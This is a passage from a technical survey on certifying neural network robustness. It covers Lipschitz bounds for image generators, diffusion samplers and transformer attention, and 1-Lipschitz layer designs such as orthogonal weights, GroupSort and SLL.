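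At radius 0.1, ZLip gave tighter bounds than LipSDP for networks with up to eight hidden layers. At nine layers, LipSDP's bound was tighter but took about a thousand times longer to compute. ZLip did less well on networks with many inputs. On an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, ZLip gave a bound of 93,400 in about a second, while LipSDP gave 15,200 in just over four minutes.

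For image generators, they used the decoders of variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to reconstruct images from latent vectors, and the generators of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. DCGAN is a convolutional GAN. The table gives average bounds for latent boxes of radius 0.05. The last column shows how much each pixel value could change on average, according to ZLip's bound, if the latent vector moved by 0.05:

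| Generator | ZLip | Fast-Lip | Average pixel change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small VAE | 681 | 6,300 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, large VAE | 6,560 | 57 million | 0.42 |
| MNIST, DCGAN | 434,000 | 22 million | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, small VAE | 4,070 | 11,300 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional VAE | 5,970 | 61,600 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, DCGAN | 2.1 million | 46 million | 34 |

For the large MNIST VAE, ZLip's average bound was about 8,700 times smaller than Fast-Lip's. On the same network with a box radius of 0.1, replacing zonotopes with intervals only in the backward pass made the bound 27 times larger, and doing so only in the forward pass made it about 1,360 times larger.

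The bounds for the small VAEs are informative because they limit the average pixel change to a few hundredths, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DCGAN bounds are not informative at this radius. The CIFAR-10 bound allows an average change of 34, although DCGAN's pixel values lie between −1 and 1 and so can't change by more than 2. That bound rules out some changes only when the latent change is below about 0.003. Jordan and Dimakis give no lower bounds for the generators, so the DCGANs may be steep or the bounds may be loose.

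### A generator as the threat model

Norms describe pixel noise well but fog, lighting or a turned head poorly, because these can change every pixel by a large amount without changing what the image shows. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use a generator to define such changes. The generator g takes an image x and a latent vector z, and the threat model is the set of images g(z, x) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. They train g on pairs of images, such as a photograph and the same photograph in fog.

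Dividing the classifier's certified radius by the generator's Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius for latent changes. For the small MNIST VAE, whose constant is bounded by 681, a classifier radius of 1 gives a latent radius of only 0.0015. Wong and Kolter avoid using the generator's constant by applying randomised smoothing to the latent vector, which certifies the generator and classifier together.

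For 12 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, they chose latent radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths of the encoded corruptions. A certificate at 3.9 therefore covers the encodings of only about half of the corruptions. Under attacks within this radius, a classifier trained against such attacks kept 66.1% accuracy, while one trained on the recorded corruptions kept 37.2%. These accuracies were measured under attack and are not certified.

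The certificate covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a real foggy photograph. Wong and Kolter prove that sufficiently good training places a close approximation of each recorded change inside the latent ball, but they note that the theorem's ideal values may be unattainable in practice. On CIFAR-10, the mean error of the best approximation was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error per pixel value, it corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9. A pixel certificate around every generated image could cover this error, but its radius would then have to be about 16 times the 0.24 that the 1-Lipschitz network reached on one CIFAR-10 photograph.

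In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) certify a generator's outputs along the line between two latent vectors. They encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and the points between the two encodings decode to the head at intermediate angles. Methods that enclose these images in a convex set fail because any convex set that contains both faces also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which is a meaningless overlay of the two.

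A ReLU network turns a line segment into a chain of segments, with a new corner wherever a neuron switches on or off. The ApproxLine method follows this chain through the decoder and then the classifier. When the chain has too many pieces, it replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes. The result is still a proof, and the method could handle a decoder and classifier with almost 100,000 neurons combined.

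Mirman and colleagues proved that at least 32 of 40 attributes, such as baldness, stayed the same along a path that turns a head. They proved this for 30 attributes along a path that adds a moustache to one face. They also proved that the classifier's "no beard" label was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of that path, a much more precise result than random sampling could achieve in the same time.

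These proofs cover only the images on a one-dimensional path, so they do not cover small pixel changes to those images. They also depend on the decoder's output. If the decoder adds a beard to the face halfway through the turn, a change of label there would result from an error in the decoder. Mirman and colleagues therefore distinguish between testing a classifier with a trusted generator, testing a generator with a trusted classifier, and checking only whether the two agree.

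Latent distance has no natural unit either, and equal latent steps may change an image by very different amounts. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) adds a training loss that encourages the generator to change images steadily between two latent vectors. This can make latent distance more meaningful, but the loss does not guarantee steady change.

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* that collecting data is another obstacle, because the generator needs enough training images for each kind of change. They instead use two text prompts to choose a direction in a vision–language model's embedding space. As the embedding of a gyoza picture moves towards "triangular", the label stays the same until 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, where it changes to samosa. This calculation is exact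 for the embeddings, but it assumes that a more triangular gyoza would move the image embedding along the same path.

### A smooth generator limits robustness

A small Lipschitz constant for a generator makes its images easier to control but also places the classes close together. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that if a smooth generator produces the data from Gaussian latent vectors, no classifier can be very robust on most images.

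The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set A of latent vectors has probability Φ(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, then the set of all vectors within a distance t of A has probability at least Φ(a + t). The probability is exactly Φ(a + t) when A is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

Suppose a classifier divides the generated images into two equally likely classes. The latent vectors of each class have probability 1/2, so a = 0, and expanding either class by t adds at least Φ(t) − 1/2 of probability from the other. Adding both directions, at least 2Φ(t) − 1 of all latent vectors lie within t of the other class. This is 68% for t = 1 and 95% for t = 2. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, a latent change of t moves the image by at most Lt. For 95% of images, some change of at most 2L therefore alters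 the decision, so no certificate for such a classifier can exceed 2L on those images.

More classes make the limit stricter. For each of ten equally likely classes, the other nine together have probability 0.9, and at least 89% of latent vectors lie within a distance of 1 of another class.

Whether 2L is small depends on the norm of the images. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average norm equals that of the latent vectors, which is about √d for d latent dimensions. If L is 1 after this scaling, 2L is 20% of the average norm for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. Adding latent dimensions reduces this percentage only if the generator uses them. If it ignores them, the scaling increases L in proportion to √d and the percentage stays the same.

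They tested the limit with DCGAN generators with 100 latent dimensions. The table shows the size of change that must be enough to alter the decision for at least a quarter of generated images, as a percentage of the average norm. Beside each limit is the largest corresponding value that they measured for any classifier:

| Kind of change | House numbers: limit | Measured | CIFAR-10: limit | Measured |
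|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 1.6% | 0.66% | 1.6% | 0.36% |
| Image, staying within the generator's range | 36% | 3.3% | 10% | 0.83% |
| Image, any change | 36% | 1.4% | 10% | 0.20% |

The latent limits are within a factor of five of the measurements, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers changed their decisions after image changes 12 to 50 times smaller than the limit. Smoothness of the data therefore explains little of the classifiers' fragility, and the theorem allows much more robust classifiers.

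The image limits are also estimates, because Fawzi and colleagues measured the generator's smoothness with a gradient search around 100 latent vectors. If the search missed steeper directions, the true limits are higher. A proven upper bound on L would make the limit rigorous, but if that bound were as large as those for DCGAN above, the limit would be uninformative.

A change in the classifier's decision is not necessarily a mistake. The theorem applies to every way of labelling the images, including the correct one, so some of these changes may turn a picture of one class into a genuine picture of another. Fawzi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human vision and conclude that, if small changes cannot fool it, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and high-dimensional. The theorem also bounds only the norm of a change, and a change of 10% may be easy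 to see.

Real images might not come from such a generator. A model with a separate generator for each class can leave wide gaps between the classes, and the argument above then fails because the overall map is not smooth. *Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models* (2024) lists later work that derives limits for broader data distributions and for conditional generators. If the generator only approximates the true distribution, Fawzi and colleagues add the distance between the two to their limit on average robustness, but nobody knows that distance for natural images.

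### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise n in the current image x, and the sampler subtracts part of that estimate. A one-number example shows why this is hard to bound. Suppose the data are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the current noise level is σ. The best estimate is

n = σx/(s² + σ²).

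If σ = √t, as is approximately true near the end of sampling in common schedules, the estimate changes with time at a rate of about x/(2s²√t). This rate grows without limit as t approaches zero, so the network has no finite Lipschitz constant in t. But an attacker who changes the starting noise does not change the times at which the sampler runs the network, so the certificate depends only on sensitivity to x, which is σ/(s² + σ²) here. Using σ as the time variable would also keep the rate finite in this example.

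Sensitivity to x is a different problem because its peak, 1/(2s), is large in directions where the data hardly vary. Images have many such directions, because neighbouring pixels usually change together.

Every step in the example pulls nearby inputs together, but the product bound over the steps cannot account for this. With s = 1 and a starting noise level of 80, many small steps together shrink the distance between two inputs by a factor of about 80, whereas the product bound allows it to grow by a factor of 80. The bound is therefore about 6,400 times too large, or 64 million times too large for s = 0.01.

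Using more steps does not make this worse, because each correction becomes smaller and the product approaches a fixed limit. A loose bound on the network does far more damage. If the bound on its sensitivity to x were ten times too large at every step, the limit would rise from 80 to 80¹⁰, about 10¹⁹.

Even an exact global constant can be large when the data form separate groups. Suppose half the data lie around −1 and half around 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. A deterministic sampler with very small steps preserves the order of its inputs, so it maps each percentile of the noise to the same percentile of the data. Its slope is the noise density at the input divided by the data density at the output. The slope is about 0.4 at the middle of each group, but about 745 halfway between the groups, where there are almost no data. A certificate based on the global constant would be nearly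 2,000 times smaller than one based on the slope at the middle of a group, although only about 2% of the samples fall between −0.5 and 0.5.

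## Can transformer encoders be bounded?

Most image and text encoders are now transformers, and their central component, self-attention, has no global Lipschitz constant. Self-attention has a Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, but the known bounds are large, and multiplying them across the layers of a deep encoder gives an extremely large overall bound.

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, one for each image patch or piece of text. Each of its blocks contains a self-attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward network consists of weight matrices and activation functions, so the product bound covers it, but attention needs a different argument.

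### Dot-product attention

For each token xᵢ, an attention layer computes a weighted average of all the tokens and multiplies it by a learned matrix V:

yᵢ = V · Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ

The weights Pᵢⱼ come from the scores (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ)/√k, where Q and K are two more learned matrices and k is the number of entries in Qxᵢ. A softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights depend on the input, whereas a linear layer multiplies every input by the same matrix.

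*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. The argument works even when each token is a single number. If the tokens are 0, R and −R, and Q, K and V all equal 1, the first token's scores are all 0, so its attention weights are all 1/3 and its output is 0. The derivative of this output with respect to the first token is the variance of the three tokens plus 1/3, or (2R² + 1)/3. This is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100.

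For R = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.3 changes its output from 0 to about 9.5, because the token at 10 receives about 95% of the weight. The farther apart the other tokens are, the less the first token has to move before one of them receives most of the weight, and the more its output changes. Kim and colleagues show that adding biases to the queries Qxᵢ and keys Kxⱼ does not prevent this.

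Restricting inputs to a bounded set makes the Lipschitz constant finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) states that this restriction is not a significant limitation in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. But Kim and colleagues had already warned that a finite constant can be too large to be useful, and that each attention layer receives inputs from a different range, which depends on the weights of earlier layers.

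### Layer normalisation

Most transformers control that range by normalising the tokens. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Before the scale and shift, every token with D entries has length √D. Castin, Ablin and Peyré point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) that attention therefore receives tokens within a fixed radius R, which depends only on the normalisation layer's parameters.

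The difficulty is then in the normalisation step, whose slope is large when a token's entries are nearly equal. If two tokens each have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001, normalisation places them 1,000 times as far apart. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *LipsFormer* that layer normalisation is not Lipschitz, whereas Kim and colleagues state that it is and give a bound. The disagreement probably comes from a small constant ε that implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the slope cannot exceed 1/√ε, or about 316. But an encoder like ViT-L/14 has two normalisation layers in each of its 24 blocks, and multiplying the bounds for all 48 layers gives about 10¹²⁰.

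A local bound avoids most of this. Suppose a token has 1,024 entries with a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving it by up to 3.2 in the ℓ2 norm reduces the standard deviation by at most 3.2/√1,024 = 0.1, so the normalisation has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 within that distance. The proof must then show that no token moves farther than 3.2, which requires a bound on all the earlier layers.

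Castin and colleagues suggest a shortcut for RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that only rescales each token to a fixed length. They absorb its learned scale into the attention matrices and apply their attention bound to tokens of length 1. However, the resulting bound leaves out the slope of the rescaling, which is one divided by the token's original length.

### Bounds from token length and token count

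For n tokens of length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that one attention head has a Lipschitz constant of at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where A = KᵀQ/√k and the norms of the matrices are spectral norms. When R is large, the bound grows like R²√n, so doubling the length of the tokens makes it four times larger and quadrupling their number doubles it. A similar bound holds for masked attention, in which each token uses only itself and the tokens before it.

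The factor √n comes from inputs on which many tokens give most of their weight to the same one. If n outputs all copy one token, changing that token by d moves every output by d, which is a total distance of √n · d. Castin and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. When V is the identity matrix, the true constant is at least

√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2γR²)),

where γ is a number computed from the eigenvalues of A. In BERT and GPT-2, two widely studied language models, they found γR² to be between about 100 and 1,000. The denominator is then practically 1, and the lower bound is √(n − 1).

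The upper bound therefore grows with the number of tokens at the right rate, but it may still be far too large. Because γ is never larger than ‖A‖, the upper bound is at least about 350 times the lower bound when γR² is 100. Castin and colleagues show that the growth in R and n is attained together when n is about e^(2γR²), which for the same γR² would be roughly 10⁸⁷ tokens.

They also measured slopes on extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT, the slope grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so quadrupling n raised the slope by only about 40%. On inputs constructed to be sensitive, it grew like √n. In the pre-trained GPT-2, the slope sometimes grew faster than √n on ordinary text, apparently because the token vectors also changed in length as the sequences grew.

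### Bounds from the attention weights

The bound above covers every set of attention weights that tokens of length R could produce. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, use the weights at the actual input instead. If X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens and P is the matrix of attention weights, the slope of a head is at most

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖m),

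where m is the steepest slope of the softmax for any token. They prove that the softmax slope for one token is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are its two largest weights. When two tokens share the weight equally, this is 0.5, the largest possible value. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02, and with equal weights on 196 tokens about 0.005. Attention is therefore most sensitive when it is divided between a few tokens, because a small change in the scores then shifts a lot of weight.

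On ViT-L, a large vision transformer, the formula for the softmax slope had a mean relative error of 0.035, compared with 0.85 for an earlier formula. Yudin and colleagues also tested their complete attention bound on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and found it tighter than earlier bounds across the model's heads and layers. In theory, their bound can grow faster with the number of tokens, n, than Castin and colleagues' bound, because ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to n, but m was small enough in these tests to more than offset that growth.

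This bounds the slope at one input, but a certificate requires the largest slope anywhere in a ball. If a head has weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the two scores differ by about 4.6. If the scores are equal for any image in the ball, m rises from 0.02 to 0.5 there, and the second term of the bound becomes 25 times larger. We therefore need to bound the scores throughout the ball before we can use the smaller value of m.

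Yudin and colleagues also trained vision transformers with a penalty on the softmax slope. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one version raised accuracy under a four-step attack from 13.1% to 18.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.8%. The penalty also reduced the whole model's measured slopes, but neither result certifies a prediction.

### The product over a deep encoder

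An attention layer usually runs several heads in parallel. Yudin and colleagues bound the layer by adding the heads' constants, but because the heads share an input and the layer concatenates their outputs, the square root of the sum of the squared constants is also a valid bound. For 16 heads with equal constants, this bound is 4 times smaller. Over 24 layers, the reduction can reach a factor of 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion.

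The bound for a full encoder is still far too large. Yudin and colleagues tighten Castin and colleagues' bound to ‖V‖√n(1 + 2R²‖A‖). With 257 tokens, as in ViT-L/14, ‖V‖ = 1 and R²‖A‖ = 100, the bound for a single head is about 3,200. Adding 1 for the residual connection and multiplying over 24 blocks gives about 10⁸⁴, without counting the feed-forward layers or the normalisation.

Better bounds for the individual layers would not be enough. Suppose every attention layer had a true constant of 16, which is the lower bound for 257 tokens. With residual connections, the product over 24 blocks would be 17²⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁹, and a margin of 2 would certify a radius of about 4 × 10⁻³⁰. The true constant of the encoder may be far smaller than this product, because the worst input for one layer is probably not what the previous layer produces. Showing this would require a method that follows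 a perturbation through several attention layers at once.

### Squared-distance attention and LipsFormer

Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention layer, replacing the inner product with the score −‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖²/√k so that distant tokens receive little weight. In the example with tokens 0, 10 and −10, moving the first token to 0.3 now moves its output to 0.3 instead of 9.5. The layer is Lipschitz for inputs of any size, provided Q and K are the same matrix. The bound grows roughly like log n in the ℓ∞ norm and √n · log n in ℓ2.

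For a single head with scalar tokens, the steepest slopes that a search found grew with the number of tokens n at the same rate as the ℓ∞ bound, though the bound's constant factor may still be loose. With 257 tokens, 16 heads of dimension 64 and weight matrices of norm 1, the ℓ2 formula gives a bound of about 115 per layer. Multiplying over 24 layers with residual connections gives about 4 × 10⁴⁹.

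The change did little harm to accuracy. In a test of next-character prediction on English text at a fixed learning rate, the best loss was 1.008 with squared-distance attention and 1.017 with ordinary attention, which failed to train beyond 10 layers. Dividing each squared-distance layer by its ℓ∞ bound, which makes the layer 1-Lipschitz in that norm, raised the best loss to 1.029, and reaching that loss took 16 layers.

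LipsFormer replaces more of the transformer. Its normalisation subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the normalisation's Lipschitz constant is close to 1. Its attention scales the queries, keys and values to length at most 1, with a small ε in the denominator. Its residual connections multiply each block's output by a small factor such as 0.1 or 0.2. A version based on Swin, an established vision transformer, reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet without the usual gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training.

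That figure is ordinary accuracy, and the model's Lipschitz bound is very large because it contains the factor 2n(n − 1)/√ε. For n = 257 tokens and ε = 10⁻⁶, an attention layer with all other factors equal to 1 has a bound of about 130 million. Qi and colleagues designed the model for stable training. They guarantee the bound at the start of training, when the weight norms are known, but do not constrain the weight matrices afterwards.

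### Bounds enforced throughout training

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, constrain the weights after every training step. They remove layer normalisation, divide the attention scores by k instead of √k, and use residual connections that average a token with the block's output:

(N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · block(x),

where N is the number of layers. If every block has a constant of K, the whole stack has a constant of at most e^(K−1), however deep it is. For K = 1, the bound is therefore 1 at any depth.

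The blocks keep a Lipschitz constant of 1 only while the tokens stay small. When the limit on the weight norms exceeds 1, tokens can grow from layer to layer, and attention becomes more sensitive as they grow. The algorithm therefore first bounds the size of the tokens at every layer, then uses these bounds to calculate the constants.

The models had 145 million parameters and were trained to predict the next token of internet text. Spectral normalisation scales down a whole matrix when its norm is too large, whereas the two capping methods mainly reduce the singular values near or above the limit.

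| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | none | 39.4% |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Second baseline (Modula) | none | none | 37.4% |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |

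Matching the tuned baseline required a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The model with a bound of 10 had little more than half the baseline's accuracy. On a much easier task, a three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare's text reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, so a model at that scale can combine a small bound with reasonable accuracy.

The constrained models trained stably without any of the usual normalisation, but the same architecture diverged without the constraints. In one batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ and 148,480 in the tuned baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take the smaller value as a sign that the bound is loose. It probably is, but small values do not prove that slopes are small. For example, sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000.

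A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is worthless as a certificate. The certified radius would be smaller than 10⁻²⁶⁰ for any realistic margin, while the smallest possible change to a 32-bit floating-point number near 1 is about 10⁻⁷, so the certificate would cover only the unchanged input.

Even the bound of 10 certifies less than it appears to, because Newhouse and colleagues measure each vector by the root mean square of its entries. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the ℓ2 norm of the score vector is about 224 times its root mean square, so the constant in the margin theorem is about 2,240. A margin of 2 then certifies changes of up to 0.0006 to each token's embedding, whose own root mean square is at most 1. Replacing a word would normally change its embedding by far more.

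### Claims of certified transformers

Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, as far as they knew, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider the Lipschitz designs for transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. Several earlier papers might seem to contradict this.

*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes the linear maps inside attention orthogonal and bounds the softmax part separately. It claims better deterministic certificates than earlier work on transformers, but these are for language tasks, and their radii can't be compared with those for images. *CertViT* adjusts the weights of a pre-trained vision transformer to lower its Lipschitz bound. It calls the result certified robustness, which is consistent with Brau and colleagues' judgement if the radii are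 small.

Other work avoids attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) describes tight bounds for transformers as a significant challenge and builds on ShiftViT, which replaces attention with shifts of image features. *LipNeXt* (2026) also uses shifts, on the grounds that attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control", and scales certified vision models to a billion parameters. These models borrow other design choices from transformers, but their certificates do not show that attention can be bounded tightly.

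A certificate can also start partway through a transformer. *WARP* (2026), a method for correcting individual errors in language models, certifies a ball around a vector inside the network, using the norms of two weight matrices after that point. The certificate does not cover changes to the text, because nothing bounds how far such changes move the internal vector.

### The requirement for image–text models

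In the earlier example of matching an image with one of two texts, an image encoder with Lipschitz constant L has a certified radius of about 0.79/L. To certify the radius of 0.24 that the 1-Lipschitz network reached on one CIFAR-10 photograph, L could be at most 3.3. In an encoder with 24 blocks, each block could then increase distances by only about 5% on average.

No bound discussed here comes close to this for a pre-trained encoder. Squared-distance attention and LipsFormer change the function the encoder computes, so a developer could not insert them into an existing CLIP model without changing its behaviour. The encoder would need retraining, and so would the text encoder if the certificate is to cover changes to its input embeddings. Randomised smoothing needs no Lipschitz bound on the encoder, and *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026)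 similarly uses random noise to certify vision transformers with high probability.

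## Can a network be built so that its certificate is tight?

Much of the product bound's looseness comes from layers that stretch some directions more than others, because the most stretched directions of neighbouring layers rarely line up. If every layer preserves all distances, no direction is stretched more than another, and the product bound is 1, which is the network's exact Lipschitz constant. A pipeline made of such networks also has a bound of 1.

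Keeping each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 is not enough to make the certificate tight. Dividing the matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) by their spectral norms gives diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1). The product bound is then 1, but the two layers together shrink every input by a factor of 100. The bound is as loose as before, but the looseness now appears as tiny margins instead of a large constant.

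A network that preserved every distance exactly could only rotate, reflect and shift its input, so it could draw only flat decision boundaries. The practical aim is to preserve the length of small changes almost everywhere, while letting the activation functions fold the space so that some distant inputs move close together.

### Orthogonal weight matrices

A square matrix Q preserves lengths exactly when QᵀQ = I, in which case it is orthogonal. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight separately and would soon break this condition. The Cayley transform avoids the problem by computing Q from a matrix θ that the optimiser can change freely:

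A = θ − θᵀ, Q = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A).

Since Aᵀ = −A, the number xᵀAx is 0 for every vector x. No nonzero x can therefore satisfy Ax = x, so I − A is always invertible. Transposing Q changes the sign of A, which gives Qᵀ = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. The factors commute, so they cancel in the product and QᵀQ = I.

For example, if A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), then Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Any other θ would also give an orthogonal Q. The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, is also orthogonal for any θ.

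A Fourier transform splits a convolution into a small matrix for each spatial frequency, and the Cayley transform can be applied to each matrix. But as Brau and colleagues explain, the network must then compute a Fourier transform and its inverse at every layer built this way, even after training.

*LipNeXt* instead keeps the weight matrices orthogonal during the update itself. Each training step multiplies a matrix by exp(Δ), where Δ is small and skew-symmetric like A above, so a few terms of the series are usually enough. The omitted terms cause small errors that accumulate, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

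LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move a quarter of the feature channels by one position, with equal numbers moving in each of four directions. A shift only reorders values, so it preserves distances. Without shifts, certified accuracy fell to 53.6%, because the network could no longer combine information from different parts of the image.

The paper justifies this choice with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem holds for kernels up to about half the width of the image, which includes those used in practice, but fails for some wider ones. For example, on a ring of three pixels, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves every distance.

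### Why sorting replaces ReLU

ReLU never increases a distance, but it blocks every change to a neuron that is off. If half the neurons in a layer are off and a change is spread evenly over all the neurons, its length shrinks by a factor of √2. Over 20 such layers, it would shrink by a factor of 1,024. Gradients shrink in the same way as they pass backwards through the network during training.

Limiting the norms of a network's weights restricts the functions it can represent. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both weight matrices then have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2 while the true constant is 1. If we limit both norms to 1, the same network computes only |x|/2. In their 2022 paper on Lipschitz networks, Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Anil and co-workers that no network with norm-limited weights and any nondecreasing activation function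 can exactly represent a nonlinear function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

Anil and co-workers proposed GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. The usual version, called MaxMin or MinMax, uses groups of two and turns (a, b) into their maximum and minimum. It either keeps or swaps the two entries of a small change to the input, so the length of the change stays the same. Two distant inputs can still map to the same output, as when (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (1, 0).

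A network that uses sorting as its activation and has weight matrices of norm 1 can compute the absolute value exactly. It maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorts this to (|x|, −|x|)/√2, then subtracts the second entry from the first and divides the result by √2 to get |x|.

LipNeXt applies the absolute value directly to three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. This has the same effect on small changes as MinMax, and it slightly raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, from 72.7% to 73.2%.

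### A residual layer derived from the slope inequality

Adding a block's input to its output normally raises the bound from L to 1 + L. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), which Araujo, Havens and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a residual connection and still has a constant of at most 1. In the notation of Kuang and colleagues, it computes

h − 2WT⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix for which T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite.

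The proof uses the same slope inequality as LipSDP. Let Δh be the difference between two inputs, and let Δv = WᵀΔh and Δz be the resulting differences before and after ReLU. The squared length of the output difference is

‖Δh‖² − 4ΔvᵀT⁻¹Δz + 4ΔzᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹Δz.

The condition on T lets us replace WᵀW in the last term with T, which can only increase the total. This gives an upper bound of

‖Δh‖² − 4 Σ (Δvᵢ·Δzᵢ − Δzᵢ²)/Tᵢ.

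The slope inequality says that every bracket is at least zero, so the output difference is no longer than the input difference.

With one neuron, W = 1 and T = 1, the layer computes h − 2·ReLU(h), which equals −|h|. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kink, even though it uses ReLU. The general rule for residual connections would give this layer a bound of 3.

The choice of T determines how much the layer can change its input. An earlier design, the convex potential layer (CPL), uses the squared spectral norm of W for every entry of T. If W = diag(10, 0.1), CPL divides by 100 for both neurons, so the second neuron changes its entry of h by at most 0.02%. SLL can use 100 for the first neuron and 0.01 for the second, which turns each entry of h into minus its absolute value. In general, SLL computes each entry of T from the absolute entries of WᵀW and a set of trainable positive numbers.

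### Other constructions

Other 1-Lipschitz layers differ mainly in when they enforce the constraint and how much computation this takes:

| Method | Construction | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Parseval networks | penalise the difference between WᵀW and I | weights are only close to orthogonal |
| Spectral normalisation | divide W by its spectral norm | can shrink all other directions |
| AOL | rescale each column of W using the entries of WᵀW | close to orthogonal only after training |
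| BCOP | build a convolution from small orthogonal matrices | repeated steps to make each matrix orthogonal |
| SOC | matrix exponential of a convolution | computes the series for every input |
| LOT | W(WᵀW)^(−1/2) | needs a matrix square root |
| Cholesky | make W orthogonal with a triangular factor of WᵀW | needs a matrix factorisation |
| BRO | reflect the input in a learned subspace | convolutions need Fourier transforms |
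| Sandwich | choose weights that satisfy the LipSDP condition | convolutions need Fourier transforms |

AOL divides each column by the square root of a sum of absolute entries of WᵀW. *LipNeXt* prints the formula without the square root, and that version would not be 1-Lipschitz. For a single weight of 0.1, the sum is 0.01. Dividing the weight by the sum gives 10, while dividing it by the square root of the sum gives 1.

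### Training for a large margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins close to zero, and its certified radii are then valid but too small to be useful. The training loss therefore has to reward large margins. To certify a radius of ε, a network with Lipschitz constant L needs a margin above √2·L·ε, which is about 0.2 for L = 1 and ε = 36/255.

A hinge loss penalises the shortfall, max(0, √2·L·ε − M), where the margin M is negative if the network predicts the wrong class. The loss is zero once M reaches √2·L·ε. Other losses subtract an offset from the correct class's score before computing the usual cross-entropy, which has the same effect as adding it to every wrong class's score, as Tsuzuku and colleagues do. The AOL version also divides the scores by a temperature, because the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network may differ by only a few tenths. If the correct class leads a single rival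 by 0.2 after the offset, the softmax gives it a probability of only 55% at a temperature of 1, but 98% at 0.05. A low temperature therefore lets the loss concentrate on examples that have not yet reached the required margin.

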